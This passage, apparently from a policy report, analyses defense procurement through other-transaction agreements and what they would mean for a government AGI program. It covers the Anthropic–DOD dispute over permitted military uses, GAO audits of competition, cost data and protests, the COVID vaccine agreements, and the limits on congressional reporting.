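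OpenAI announced its own classified-network agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard but said it had secured much the same limits Anthropic wanted. The table compares the three positions.

| | DOD's demand | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Any lawful use | Most uses, with two exclusions | All lawful purposes |
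| Domestic surveillance | Whatever the law allows | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | Whatever the law allows | No lethal autonomous warfare | Limits set by reference to DOD's own directive |
| Who interprets the limits | DOD | Anthropic, through the contract | Mainly DOD |

OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It says DOD can reach its models only through the company's own cloud, where OpenAI has "full discretion" over its safety software and can check whether anyone crosses its red lines. It also says that cleared employees will be involved and that it could end the agreement if the government broke the terms.

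In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, found that the agreement's published terms do not settle whether OpenAI could block a lawful use. The terms permit all lawful uses, but OpenAI says it controls software that could block some of them. OpenAI also says the agreement locks in today's surveillance and weapons rules, even if the government later loosens them, but the published language offers only limited support for this.

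OpenAI added the sentence on domestic surveillance in early March, after a public backlash. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the word "intentionally" could allow the system to produce information about Americans as a by-product of another task. A drafter who wants to prohibit a use should define it by its results and name the person who decides whether a particular use is prohibited.

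### Disputes and termination without the usual rules

Under a standard FAR contract, the Contract Disputes Act sets the process for resolving disputes. The company must usually keep working until the dispute is resolved, and if it wins, it usually receives money. For example, more than 3,000 employees asked Google to cancel its earlier work on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. But if the contract was under the FAR, stopping work would probably have been a serious breach, according to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Google finished the work and declined to seek the next contract.

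The Contract Disputes Act does not cover OT agreements, so the parties have only the remedies they negotiated, as Tillipman explains. If an agreement does not address whether the company must keep working during a dispute, DOD could lose a system it needs, and the company could have no quick way to stop a use it considers forbidden.

When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product under the FAR, the seller's standard terms, including its limits on use, apply by default. An OT agreement has no default terms, so the side with more bargaining power can shape the agreement. In an AGI program, that could be either side, depending on how many companies were still willing to take part.

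Termination protects a developer less than it seems to, because by the time the company withdraws its model, the use it objects to has already happened. The company may also be unable to withdraw the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

A company's direct agreement with DOD may also cover only some of the military's use of its model. Claude reached classified networks through a platform run by Palantir, a data software company. The rules for that use could depend on Anthropic's commercial contract with Palantir and on Palantir's contract with DOD. To keep safety conditions consistent, an AGI program would have to apply them to every company involved in supplying the model.

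The most important lesson may be that DOD's pressure depended little on the 2025 agreement. The pressure came from supply chain laws and the Defense Production Act, which apply whatever an agreement contains. Better dispute terms would have given both sides a process to follow but could not have prevented the designation. Congress could offer more protection by requiring a program's officials to finish the agreed dispute process before excluding a company for rejecting a contract term. It could keep an exception for evidence of actual sabotage.

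It is unclear what happened to Anthropic's prototype agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, states that DOD cancelled its contracts with the company. But the government argued in the California case that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and Judge Lin attributed this to her temporary order from March.

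### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts because DOD had used two different supply chain statutes. The courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond before acting. She also found that the designation went beyond what the first statute, section 3252 of title 10, allows. That statute concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. DOD had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and Anthropic could not alter a model once DOD had installed it. The government still argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

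The judge did not order DOD to buy anything. DOD could still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. A similar ruling would therefore do little to protect an AGI developer's income, although the developer could keep its other customers.

Anthropic challenged the second designation, made under section 4713 of title 41, in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. At a May hearing, two of the three judges doubted that they could second-guess the secretary, while the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On September 25, the court upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's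 responsibility and that he had acted within the statute and the Constitution.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request still seemed to be pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

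For now, DOD can exclude Claude under one statute even though a judge has rejected its use of the other. If the appeals ruling stands, a company negotiating with an AGI program will have to assume that it could lose far more than the contract by rejecting a term. Tillipman warned in Washington Technology that companies afraid to negotiate will accept what the government demands. That may produce faster agreements, but it would also make developers less likely to insist on a right to stop unsafe training.

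### The Genesis Mission and civilian agencies

Congress could place an AGI program in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories are central to the Genesis Mission. The department's agreements with AI companies have so far been looser than DOD's. In December 2025 it announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations, including all four companies that had signed with DOD. Such memoranda record what the parties hope to do together and normally commit no money. The mission funds projects through separate awards, which are on average far smaller than DOD's $200 million ceilings.

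A memorandum is easy to sign and leaves both sides free to withdraw, which suits an early exchange of ideas. It would not assure a company that the government would pay for a data center. The government would still have to negotiate a binding agreement before serious work could start.

A civilian program might not avoid the dispute over permitted uses either. After the president's order in February, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. Judge Lin later ruled that the department's order to stop using Anthropic's products was unlawful. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for many agencies, has proposed requiring civilian contracts to allow "any lawful" use.

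### Small agreements and a very large program

The 2025 agreements are small compared with the cost of frontier AI. If DOD paid OpenAI the full $200 million over two years, the company would receive $100 million a year, about 1 percent of its $10 billion annualized revenue in mid-2025. Breaking Defense noted that OpenAI had raised $40 billion from investors in March 2025, fifty times the combined ceiling of the four agreements.

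Costs have risen since then. In 2026, a data center that uses a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs tens of billions of dollars to build and fill with chips. If one cost $40 billion, the combined $800 million would pay for about 2 percent of it. That money might cover part of a frontier training run, but it could not support a developer that needed new computing sites.

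The ceilings were also small compared with what Anthropic stood to lose. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly because other customers would leave. It could afford to give up the $200 million agreement. A company that had planned around $20 billion of government money would find it much harder to refuse a new term, and DOD would find it harder to drop a company that held a half-finished model.

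These agreements are still useful evidence about negotiation. They show that a leading AI company will send engineers to work with the military, and that the parties can disagree about permitted uses even when nobody disputes the price or the quality of the model. An AGI program should therefore settle permitted uses before it commits much money.

The agreements provide much less information about cost. The companies had already built their models with private money, so DOD did not have to judge whether a multibillion-dollar training budget was reasonable or decide who would pay for overruns. DOD also had four suppliers to choose from, whereas an AGI program that paid for only one or two large training runs could lose most of its work if it lost a supplier.

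## Competition and cost control: what auditors found

The 2025 agreements with AI companies are too new and too small to show whether DOD pays fair prices under OT agreements or gives rivals a fair chance. GAO's September 2025 study provides better evidence. It combined spending records for fiscal years 2021 to 2024 with interviews about a sample of 18 weapons projects.

Eight of the projects were in Army air and missile defense, four in Army long-range artillery and missiles, and six in space systems. GAO chose these areas because each had several projects using OT agreements, so its findings may not hold for the rest of DOD. None of the projects trained a general-purpose AI model. The interviews are useful for learning why experienced officials prefer one type of agreement to another, but they are of little use for estimating what an AGI program would cost.

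### Where the money went

Ten recipients accounted for $35.9 billion, or about 57 percent, of the $62.9 billion that DOD committed over the four years. Four of the ten are consortium managers, which pass most of the money on to the members that do the work, so the 57 percent share may overstate how few sellers there are.

| Type of recipient | Names | Committed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
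| Consortium managers | Advanced Technology International, National Security Technology Accelerator, Consortium Management Group, System of Systems Consortium | $24.5 billion | 39% |
| Traditional defense contractors | Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris, Raytheon | $8.2 billion | 13% |
| Nontraditional contractors | Microsoft, AstraZeneca | $3.2 billion | 5% |
| Everyone else | Various | $27.0 billion | 43% |

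The six companies in the table that are not consortium managers received $11.4 billion directly, or 18 percent of the total. Their real share is probably higher, because large defense companies can also join consortia and win projects through them. That share cannot be calculated from DOD's central records, which do not always identify the consortium member that did the work. GAO found that a few organizations receive most of the payments, but this does not establish whether a few companies do most of the work.

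In earlier work, GAO found that the consortium managers it examined kept between 0.7 and 21.3 percent of a project's value as payment. On $1 billion of AI work, that would be $7 million to $213 million, so an agency should settle the fee before it sends a large program through a consortium.

DOD has been relying somewhat less on consortia. In 2021 it committed $8.1 billion to prototypes through consortia and $7.5 billion directly. By 2024 the consortium amount had fallen to $7.0 billion and the direct amount had risen to $9.1 billion. Production agreements were a small part of the total, at about $2 billion in 2024, and the 50 largest accounted for 84 percent of production spending from 2021 through 2024.

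### Whether new companies get in

Supporters argue that OT agreements bring in new companies, and the spending figures appear to support them. About 94 percent of the money, or $59 billion, went to agreements in which at least one nontraditional contractor participated significantly.

But nontraditional contractors did not necessarily receive all of the $59 billion. If Raytheon leads a $500 million project and a nontraditional company supplies one key component, the whole $500 million counts toward the figure. DOD does not know how much of the money reached nontraditional companies.

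In the records of four consortia that GAO reviewed, nontraditional companies made up 80 to 85 percent of the members and led about 50 to 60 percent of the projects awarded from 2021 to 2023. The second figure is a share of projects rather than dollars, but it suggests that these companies do more than fill minor roles. In the sample of 18 weapons projects, the Army chose a nontraditional company as the lead contractor for only two.

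Officials said nontraditional subcontractors had nonetheless been critical to the success of their projects, supplying things like special optics for lasers and high-strength alloys for artillery. An official at the Space Development Agency said its agreements looked more like commercial contracts, which helped it attract companies that would not otherwise have worked with the agency.

Keeping these companies can be harder once production starts. Five of the 18 projects had kept their nontraditional companies for production or planned to, and seven had not decided. On two Army projects, the companies struggled with government cost requirements, partly because they had no approved accounting system. In one case, the lead contractor helped them comply, which added two or three months. In the other, the lead contractor bought the smaller company, which solved the accounting problem but left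 DOD with one fewer independent supplier.

Frontier developers already work with DOD, so an AGI program would gain little of this benefit from them. It could gain more from small firms that test models or build secure hardware but have no staff who understand government accounting.

### Why most projects planned to leave OT agreements

The ten projects that chose FAR contracts for production did so partly for practical reasons. A complex weapon may need a new factory, a network of suppliers and a maintenance plan before production can start, and these are rarely ready when the prototype is finished. Officials also said the follow-on authority did not provide for maintenance, although the newer definition of a follow-on award may ease that problem.

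Officials also wanted the standard protections of a FAR contract. They were more willing to do without them for some purchases than for others:

- **Product:** Officials saw production OT agreements as a better fit for commercial products, which they considered less risky. They preferred FAR contracts for complex new designs and very expensive purchases.
- **Company:** Officials thought an OT agreement made sense for a company with no experience of federal rules. A traditional contractor already has the required accounting systems, so DOD would be giving up protections without removing any real barrier.

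An AGI developer would probably be a commercial company with little experience of federal cost rules, which favors an OT agreement, but the product would be new, complex and extremely expensive, which favors a FAR contract. An agency could reasonably separate the purchases, using an OT agreement to develop the model and a FAR contract to buy the data center.

Habit also played a part, as officials described FAR contracts as the more culturally accepted choice for major weapons. The ten planned switches are good evidence of what DOD prefers for expensive weapons, but much weaker evidence that production OT agreements perform badly, because few major weapons programs have tried them.

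Most prototypes never reach production under either type of agreement. The Defense Innovation Unit awarded 450 prototype agreements from 2016 to 2023, and 62 projects, about 14 percent, moved on to production. Some of the others may still have been under way. A low success rate is acceptable when prototypes are cheap, since the purpose is to find out what works, but it would be a serious problem for a program whose prototypes cost billions of dollars each.

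### What DOD can learn about a company's costs

Several officials told GAO that FAR contracts gave them more information about what contractors spend. Contractors disclose most of this information under two sets of rules, which address different problems.

The federal cost accounting standards matter when a company has several customers. Suppose the same engineers work on a DOD model and the company's commercial chatbot. Without consistent rules, the company might charge DOD for 80 percent of their salaries when they spent only half their time on the DOD model.

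The rules on certified cost or pricing data apply before the two sides agree on a price. Suppose a company asks for $900 million to train a model, including $400 million for rented computing. If a supplier has already offered the same computing for $300 million, the company has to disclose the offer. If it certifies its data without disclosing it, the government can recover any resulting increase in the price.

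GAO warned that the flexibility of OT agreements could increase risk by reducing oversight of contractors' costs. It did not compare the prices of similar OT agreements and FAR contracts or find that DOD had overpaid. The most direct evidence is one official's opinion that a FAR contract would have produced a better deal on a production agreement.

The audit therefore does not establish that OT agreements cost taxpayers more, and nobody has measured the difference. They plausibly do, because a seller that knows its costs has an advantage over a buyer that does not know them.

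Defenders can answer that cost data are only one way to judge a price. If four companies offer to build the same prototype for a fixed sum, competition limits what each can charge. Milestone payments let DOD stop paying when a project fails, and companies that avoid setting up a government accounting system have no such cost to pass on to the government. These are good arguments for an early prototype with several bidders, but they are much less convincing for a second or third training run, when only one company may be left in the program, with no rival offer for comparison.

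Congress has also narrowed the difference since GAO did its interviews. The fiscal year 2026 authorization act raised the threshold for the cost accounting standards, which would hardly affect a contract worth billions. But the act also includes an exemption for nontraditional contractors that could cover most frontier developers. A traditional contractor with a FAR contract would still face the full set of rules.

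In an AGI program, DOD could therefore learn a great deal about the costs of a defense company that builds the data center but much less about those of the developer that trains the model, even if both had FAR contracts. A drafter who wants cost data from the developer should require it in the program's own law.

Officials also have few recorded lessons from earlier AI deals to draw on. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at DOD and three civilian agencies. Some agencies had used agreements outside the FAR to develop more advanced AI, but none of the four systematically recorded what it had learned, such as which data rights or testing terms had worked. All four agreed to change their policies. Until they do, officials will often know less about comparable deals than the AI developers they negotiate with.

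### A small competition and a very large award

DOD can award follow-on production without a new competition, so companies may compete only once, for the prototype. DOD can learn from that competition which company has the best early design, but it may learn very little about a fair price for the finished product.

Follow-on awards can be large. The Army's headset agreement with Microsoft allows orders worth up to $21.9 billion. GAO calls it a "production agreement," a term it uses only for awards made under the follow-on authority, so the Army did not have to let other companies compete for those orders. By April 2025 the Army had committed $1.4 billion, about 6 percent of the maximum.

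A critic can point out that one company received the rights to a decade of possible orders before its product had been shown to work in the field. A defender can reply that the Army never promised to spend $21.9 billion and was able to cut the program back when the technology fell short. GAO reported problems with hardware and software, but did not blame them on the lack of a second competition.

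In 2025 the Army planned a new competition for a redesigned headset, again through OT agreements, so the original award did not tie it to Microsoft for ten years. The award may still have discouraged other companies from developing a rival headset, since they had no obvious customer. A similar award for AI could discourage competitors more, because a developer that expects no government orders may not build the secure computing sites that classified work requires.

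#### The Oracle protest

A cloud computing project shows how quickly the sums can grow. In March 2017 DOD's innovation unit asked companies for ways to modernize military software and move it to the cloud. One of the customers was the US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. The notice was online for 12 days and drew 21 short proposals. Officials compared each proposal with the stated problem but not with the other proposals. They chose five companies for demonstrations and asked two for full proposals.

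In May the Army signed a $2.4 million prototype agreement with one of them, REAN Cloud, to move up to six of the command's applications to a commercial cloud. In August the Army added more complex work, which raised the total to $9.0 million.

In February 2018 the Army gave REAN a production agreement with a ceiling of $950 million, almost 400 times the value of the original prototype. The command's December estimate had been $117 million. The higher ceiling left room for orders from the rest of DOD. The Army's public notice mistakenly gave the award's value as $950,000.

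Oracle, which had not taken part in the competition, filed a protest. Two days later DOD told the Army to pause new orders. In March DOD cut the ceiling to $65 million and limited the agreement to the one command.

In *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), its decision on the protest, GAO ruled against the Army for two reasons. The law then required the prototype agreement to provide for a follow-on award, which it did not do, and REAN had not finished the work that the Army added in August. The Army argued that REAN had completed the parts it wanted to put into production. GAO replied that the added work had become part of the prototype project, and that the law required the company to complete the whole project. It recommended that the Army terminate the production agreement.

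GAO ruled on legal authority, so its decision is weak evidence that uncompeted awards lead to bad prices. GAO did not decide that $950 million was too much or that REAN had done poor work, and it rejected Oracle's argument that the work was too commercial to count as a prototype.

The first ground would probably carry less weight today, because Congress has since made it easier to award a follow-on that officials did not announce in advance. The statute still requires the project to be completed. If DOD kept adding tasks to an AI developer's prototype agreement, each addition could delay when it could lawfully award production without competition. Officials who want to begin production soon have a good reason to put new tasks in a separate agreement.

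The decision also shows the danger of a vague announcement. Oracle could protest without having submitted a proposal because the notice had described something different from what the command wanted, listing, for example, mapping services and data analysis that the command did not need. If an agency asked for "advanced AI" and then bought a specific type of computing cluster, it could face protests from companies that had seen no reason to compete.

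### Who can protest now

GAO will consider a timely protest that an agency had no authority to use an OT agreement, which is how Oracle's case qualified. It will not consider a protest over how the agency scored the proposals or why it picked the winner. In 2019, GAO dismissed such a protest from MD Helicopters, which the Army had declined to fund for a new scout aircraft (Solosky and McCarty 2025, *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement)*). The company then sued in a federal district court in Arizona, which also refused to hear the case and held that it belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

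That court, which hears many contract cases against the government, can consider complaints about agency actions "in connection with a procurement or proposed procurement". An OT agreement is not legally a procurement contract, so the losing company has to show a connection to one. The court's judges have not settled on a single test:

- **Hydraulics International (2022):** The Army wanted one prototype of a power unit for servicing helicopters and might later have bought 150 units without competition. The judge accepted the protest because losing the prototype competition shut the company out of the possible purchase.
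- **Raytheon (February 2025):** This case concerned a $648.5 million award in a missile interceptor program, as Blank Rome's *Claims Court Breathes Life into Another Path to Protest OTAs* (2025) reports. The judge accepted jurisdiction over OT agreements meant to give the government a direct benefit in the form of products or services.
- **Telesto (June 2025):** The company objected to the way the Army had run the prototype phase of a business software program, as Hertling (2025), the judge in the case, explains in his opinion. He held that a company can challenge the initial decision to use an OT agreement and, later, the agency's plans for a follow-on purchase. Between those points there is "an effective jurisdictional blackout", in which no court can review what the agency does.
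- **Blue Water (2026):** In November, Morrison Foerster's *Blue Water, Murky Seas* reported that another judge had accepted jurisdiction over some OT protests. The law firm called the ruling the court's broadest claim yet.

The trend favors companies that want to protest, but the rulings come from individual judges, who do not have to follow one another. The judge in the Raytheon case asked for guidance from Congress or the appeals court.

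An AI company that lost a competition would have a fairly strong claim to a hearing if DOD planned from the start to buy the winning model for its own use. The claim would be weaker if DOD described the work as research to benefit both the government and commercial customers, because the Raytheon judge placed that sort of joint technology development at the opposite end of the range from a purchase. A general-purpose model would fit that description well, so the agreements most valuable commercially to the winner could be among the hardest for a rival to challenge.

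Protests can delay ordinary contracts, and losing companies have an interest in slowing down a competitor even when their case is weak. Both are reasons to limit protests. But a protest also drew DOD's attention to the $950 million cloud award, which DOD cut by 93 percent before GAO ruled. For an AGI program, Congress could name the body that hears protests, set a short deadline for its decision, and let work on the prototype continue in the meantime.

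### The COVID-19 vaccine agreements

GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) found that DOD, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Homeland Security had committed at least $12.5 billion through OT agreements for the pandemic response by March 2021. Seven vaccine agreements with five companies made up $8.9 billion of this. Janssen received $2.1 billion, Pfizer $2.0 billion, Sanofi $1.8 billion, Novavax $1.6 billion and AstraZeneca $1.3 billion.

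Officials cited speed as one of their main reasons, and the agreements were fast. The table compares the time from request for proposals to award for six of them with the time for awards that GAO had studied before the pandemic.

| Awards | Number studied | Median time to award |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine OT agreements | 6 | 54 days |
| Earlier DOD prototype OT agreements | 11 | Nearly 10 months |
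| Earlier FAR contracts for weapons | 129 | About 9 months |

In normal times, the OT agreements in GAO's sample took about as long as the FAR contracts. The comparison is rough because the agencies were buying very different things and the OT samples are small. But it suggests that the vaccine agreements were fast mainly because of the emergency and the shortcuts that officials took.

One shortcut was to reuse an existing agreement. Four of the vaccine awards were additions to a 20-year agreement that the Army had signed with a medical consortium in 2016, so many of the terms were already in place.

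Officials also let companies start work before the two sides had agreed on all the terms. The Army's agreements with Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca left open terms such as the total cost and parts of the clinical trials, which the parties took two to five months to settle. HHS signed an earlier agreement with AstraZeneca without deciding what intellectual property rights the government would get. An AGI program should be very reluctant to copy this, because the government would be in a poor position to negotiate for access to the weights once the developer had trained the model.

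Finally, Congress had used the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law of March 2020, to waive some of the usual controls. Lower-ranking officials could approve the largest agreements, and DOD could notify the defense committees after an award instead of 30 days before. DOD used both waivers for all five of its vaccine agreements and notified the committees within a week of each award.

The government also relied heavily on ordinary contracts. It committed $5.3 billion to Moderna's vaccine through FAR contracts, more than it gave any company through the vaccine OT agreements. An OT agreement was therefore useful in the emergency but not essential.

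#### Prices, terms and middlemen

The Pfizer purchases offer a rare chance to compare prices under an OT agreement and FAR contracts. DOD used an OT agreement to buy the first 100 million doses for about $2 billion. It used FAR contracts to buy another 200 million for $4 billion, because Pfizer had not yet delivered all the doses in the original agreement and so had not completed the "prototype". The price was about $20 a dose under both.

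The move to a FAR contract did not produce an obvious saving. That does not show that $20 was a fair price, and the first deal may have influenced the second. The case also shows that officials can stretch the word "prototype" well beyond its ordinary meaning, here to cover 100 million doses of a vaccine.

Officials valued the freedom to tailor terms. In the justifications for four of the vaccine agreements, they cited benefits such as milestone payments and custom intellectual property rights. Under a separate agreement with Regeneron for drugs against infectious diseases, HHS could replace a weak candidate with a more promising one without starting a new purchase. HHS estimated that this saved up to nine months. An AGI program could benefit similarly if a training method stopped producing results and the developer wanted to try another.

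The agreements also brought in companies new to government work. Seven nontraditional organizations, including Fitbit, received a total of $19.2 million to develop wearable devices that detect COVID-19. The Army paid another company, Cue, $481 million for rapid test kits. Officials described Cue's agreement as "training wheels" because the company learned to work with the government and the government learned to use its technology.

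Advanced Technology International, a consortium manager, passed nearly all of the $7.2 billion it received to five drug companies, although spending records from the time make it look like the largest recipient. It waived its usual fixed fee and kept about 0.12 percent for its services, so the complaint that consortium managers take a large share does not apply here.

GAO also warned that a consortium manager could gain inappropriate influence over government decisions, because a manager that distributes requests and checks proposals works very close to decisions that only federal employees may make. For all six consortium agreements that GAO reviewed, DOD lacked records showing how it had assessed this risk or planned to control it. GAO did not find that a manager had steered any awards.

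HHS had the medical expertise, but its contracting staff could not keep up with the work and its OT authority covered only advanced research and development, so DOD took over much of the contracting. If Congress gave an AGI program to a civilian agency, it would need to check that the agency had the legal authority and enough experienced staff to negotiate the agreements.

### How an AGI program would differ

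The vaccine effort had a clear definition of success. Clinical trials measured whether a vaccine worked, and the Food and Drug Administration, which was not a party to the agreements, set the standards for safety and quality. No regulator certifies that a model is AGI, so the agency paying for the program might have to judge the result itself, after spending billions of dollars and promising Congress that the program would succeed.

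The government could also divide the vaccine work into stages. Awards from March to June 2020 mostly paid for development, including clinical trials, while those from July to October mostly paid for manufacturing or the first doses, according to GAO's *The Funding*. An AGI program has no such natural division, because copying a successful model would cost almost nothing and most of the money would go into computing and training before anyone knew whether the model was good enough.

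The government also backed several vaccines at once, so it did not depend on any one of them. By March 2021 it had spent $20.5 billion on vaccine development and manufacturing across at least six companies. If a single large AI data center costs $40 billion, backing several developers would cost far more than it did for vaccines, and Congress might fund only one or two. The program would then lose the competition that made it safer to rush the vaccine agreements.

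Speed also matters less when the deadline is uncertain. In 2020 a delay of a few weeks clearly meant more deaths. A few more weeks of negotiation would be a small part of an AGI program lasting several years, though supporters may believe that a race with China makes it equally urgent. The extra time could also prevent a long dispute over who controls the model.

One of the pandemic rules that a drafter might copy is already permanent. Senior procurement executives no longer need a waiver to approve prototype agreements above $500 million. The main control left to waive is the 30-day notice to Congress, and the case for waiving it is much weaker for a program that would take years than it was during the pandemic.

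## What Congress can see

DOD can sign an OT agreement without Congress's permission and, in most cases, without notifying Congress. To learn what an AGI program was buying, lawmakers would depend on DOD's annual reports, written notices of the largest awards, and GAO's audits.

### What DOD must report

Congress has changed its reporting requirements for OT agreements several times. In the mid-1990s, DOD had to report on its research OT agreements within 60 days of the end of each fiscal year and explain why it had not used a contract or grant. Congress rewrote the requirement in 1996 and repealed it in 2014, according to the U.S. Code's *Research projects*. In 2018, as spending through OT agreements rose, lawmakers again asked for an annual report.

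The table lists the main requirements and their limits.

| Law | What DOD or GAO must or may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 873, fiscal 2019 act | DOD reports yearly on prototype projects | The last deadline in the law was December 2023 |
| Section 825, fiscal 2022 act | DOD reports yearly on OT agreements and their funding | The law requires few details |
| Section 888, fiscal 2025 act | DOD tracks awards to nontraditional companies and small businesses | It deals with who gets the money, not results |
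| Section 4022 notices | DOD notifies the defense committees of the largest awards | Most agreements are too small |
| Section 4022 audit clause | GAO may examine companies' records | Some companies are exempt |

Section 873 requires the most detail. DOD must report the participants in its prototype agreements and follow-on awards, the number of prototypes, the payments, and the purpose and status of each project. It must also give examples of successes and difficulties.

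The law required these reports only through December 31, 2023. DOD has continued to produce them, and GAO found it compiling the fiscal year 2024 report in April 2025. DOD is probably now required to report by section 825, which has no end date but requires only a report on "the use of agreements" and the associated funding. DOD could arguably comply by listing companies and amounts, without telling lawmakers whether any project was on schedule. Neither law requires DOD to compare a project's cost with its original estimate, though that comparison would probably be the most useful information for a program as uncertain as AGI.

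Research agreements are harder for Congress to track than prototype agreements. Section 873 does not cover them, and DOD records them in a database that does not separate them from grants and cooperative agreements. In 2022, GAO could not determine how much DOD had committed through them. An AGI program that described its work as research could therefore spend a great deal before Congress could see the total.

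Section 888 gave DOD until December 2025 to set up a process for tracking the number and value of awards to nontraditional companies and small businesses, including those that work through a consortium. GAO published its audit three months before that deadline and said it would monitor what DOD did.

### Notices of the largest awards

The statute sets no content requirements for the 30-day notice on prototype agreements above $500 million. For large follow-on awards, DOD notifies the defense committees only when it makes the award, too late for them to object before it signs.

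None of the four 2025 agreements with AI companies was large enough to require advance notice to Congress. An AGI program could sign a $500 million agreement with each of four companies, $2 billion in all, and still not have to give that notice.

DOD has a reasonable case for some threshold. The committees could not read thousands of notices a year, and a 30-day wait would slow down small experiments that cost little if they fail. But the threshold applies to each agreement, which is a weakness for AGI because lawmakers would mainly want to know about the program as a whole.

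### GAO's access to company records

The U.S. Code normally requires agreements above $5 million to include an audit clause. The clause covers any organization that helps perform the work, so GAO could audit both an AI developer and the cloud provider that rents it computing.

A company that has given no government body audit access in the past year can sign an agreement without the audit clause. Because that agreement gives no audit access, it will not disqualify the company from the exemption when it signs a second. The company could remain exempt for as long as it avoids all other agreements that allow audits.

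The exemption also applies separately to a "subordinate element" of a company. A developer that already had audited contracts might be able to set up a new subsidiary for the AGI work and claim the exemption for it. The wording is unclear on whether this would work, and DOD could refuse to sign on those terms.

A small firm may turn down a $6 million project rather than open its books to federal auditors. That is a fair argument for the exemption, but a weak one for exempting a developer that is asking for billions of dollars and already has accountants preparing figures for its investors.

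### What the public cannot see

When a company seeks an OT agreement, DOD can refuse public-records requests for its proposal and supporting documents for five years after receiving them. The same protection covers business plans and technical information that the company submits in confidence. The provision appears in the section on research agreements, but it probably covers prototype projects too, since DOD carries them out under the same section's authority.

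Because a company's submissions are protected from disclosure for five years, outsiders could not read a developer's 2027 proposal until 2032. By then, the model it described would be obsolete and DOD might have paid for several successors. The protection does not cover the signed agreement, which helps explain how a news outlet could obtain parts of the 2025 AI agreements. DOD can still redact signed agreements on other grounds, and it redacted the 2025 agreements heavily.

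Congress also requires DOD to publish some information without a request. DOD must keep a public list of the consortia it uses, and section 825 requires procedures for a searchable public database of individual agreements and their funding. The secretary can leave out an agreement "based on national security concerns". The law does not require DOD to say how many agreements it has left out, so readers could not tell whether the database was nearly complete or missing the largest AI agreements.

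These limits do not apply to Congress in the same way. The public-records law does not authorize agencies to withhold information from lawmakers, and the section 873 report must be unclassified and carry no other markings that restrict its distribution. But DOD can move details into a classified annex. Members can generally read the annex in a secure room, though most of their personal staff cannot. It is also hard for members to question a program in public when the relevant facts are secret.

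DOD would have good reasons to classify some details of an AGI program, such as how it protects the model's weights or what the model can do in a cyberattack. It would have much weaker reasons to classify the total cost, the amount paid to each company and whether the program has missed its deadlines.

### Seven contracts out of 48

Congress needs accurate figures to act on a report, but GAO found serious errors in an important part of DOD's report for fiscal year 2023. DOD listed 48 FAR production contracts that followed successful prototype agreements. Only seven were FAR production contracts, and most of the other 41 were prototype or production OT agreements.

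The errors came from the way DOD collects the information. The federal procurement database records production OT agreements, but DOD has no reliable way to identify a FAR contract that resulted from a prototype. So each year the office of the under secretary for acquisition asks every part of the department for the information, and the officials who manage the agreements enter it by hand. In 2023 the office accidentally left a field out of the request, which officials told GAO may have caused some of the errors.

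A lawmaker who relied on the report would have thought DOD had moved almost seven times as many prototypes into FAR production as the list showed. The true number could be higher or lower than seven, because GAO's finding covers only the contracts DOD listed, not those it missed. Without a reliable count, neither supporters nor critics of OT agreements can say how often the agreements lead to equipment that troops use.

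Congress had already tried to prevent this in December 2021, when section 825 required DOD to establish procedures for identifying the original agreement and each follow-on contract or agreement. GAO was still recommending something close to this in September 2025. Officials said they had discussed changing the procurement database but had not because it was not a priority. A drafter should not assume that DOD will build a tracking system just because the law requires one.

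### Why some records name the wrong organization

GAO also checked whether the database shows which companies do the work that DOD awards through consortia. Of 2,431 records from fiscal years 2023 and 2024, 2,036 named the right company. The other 395, about 16 percent, named the consortium's manager instead.

DOD can record a consortium's projects in two ways. Suppose it signs a base agreement with a consortium manager and later awards a $60 million project for testing AI models to one of the members:

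- **As a separate award:** The project gets its own number, and the official can enter the name of the company that will test the models.
- **As a modification of the base agreement:** The database automatically copies the details of the original award into the new record. The official cannot add the testing company's name, so the $60 million appears under the manager's.

The officials who manage the agreement still have the company's name in their files, and in one case GAO found that they had reported it by hand for the annual report. But a congressional staff member using the database would not see the name, and would have to know that something was missing to ask about it.

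The 16 percent is a share of records. The share of money that Congress is missing is much higher if the mislabeled records include the biggest projects, and lower if they mostly cover small ones.

Giving every project its own number would make it harder to add up what each consortium has received than recording projects as modifications does. Congress had lacked those totals too. In September 2022 GAO reported that DOD did not know how its $24 billion in consortium prototype awards from 2019 to 2021 was divided among 28 consortia. GAO had to piece the totals together, partly from the managers' own data, and found that the medical consortium had received $8.0 billion, the armaments consortium $5.0 billion and the aviation and missile consortium $2.6 billion.

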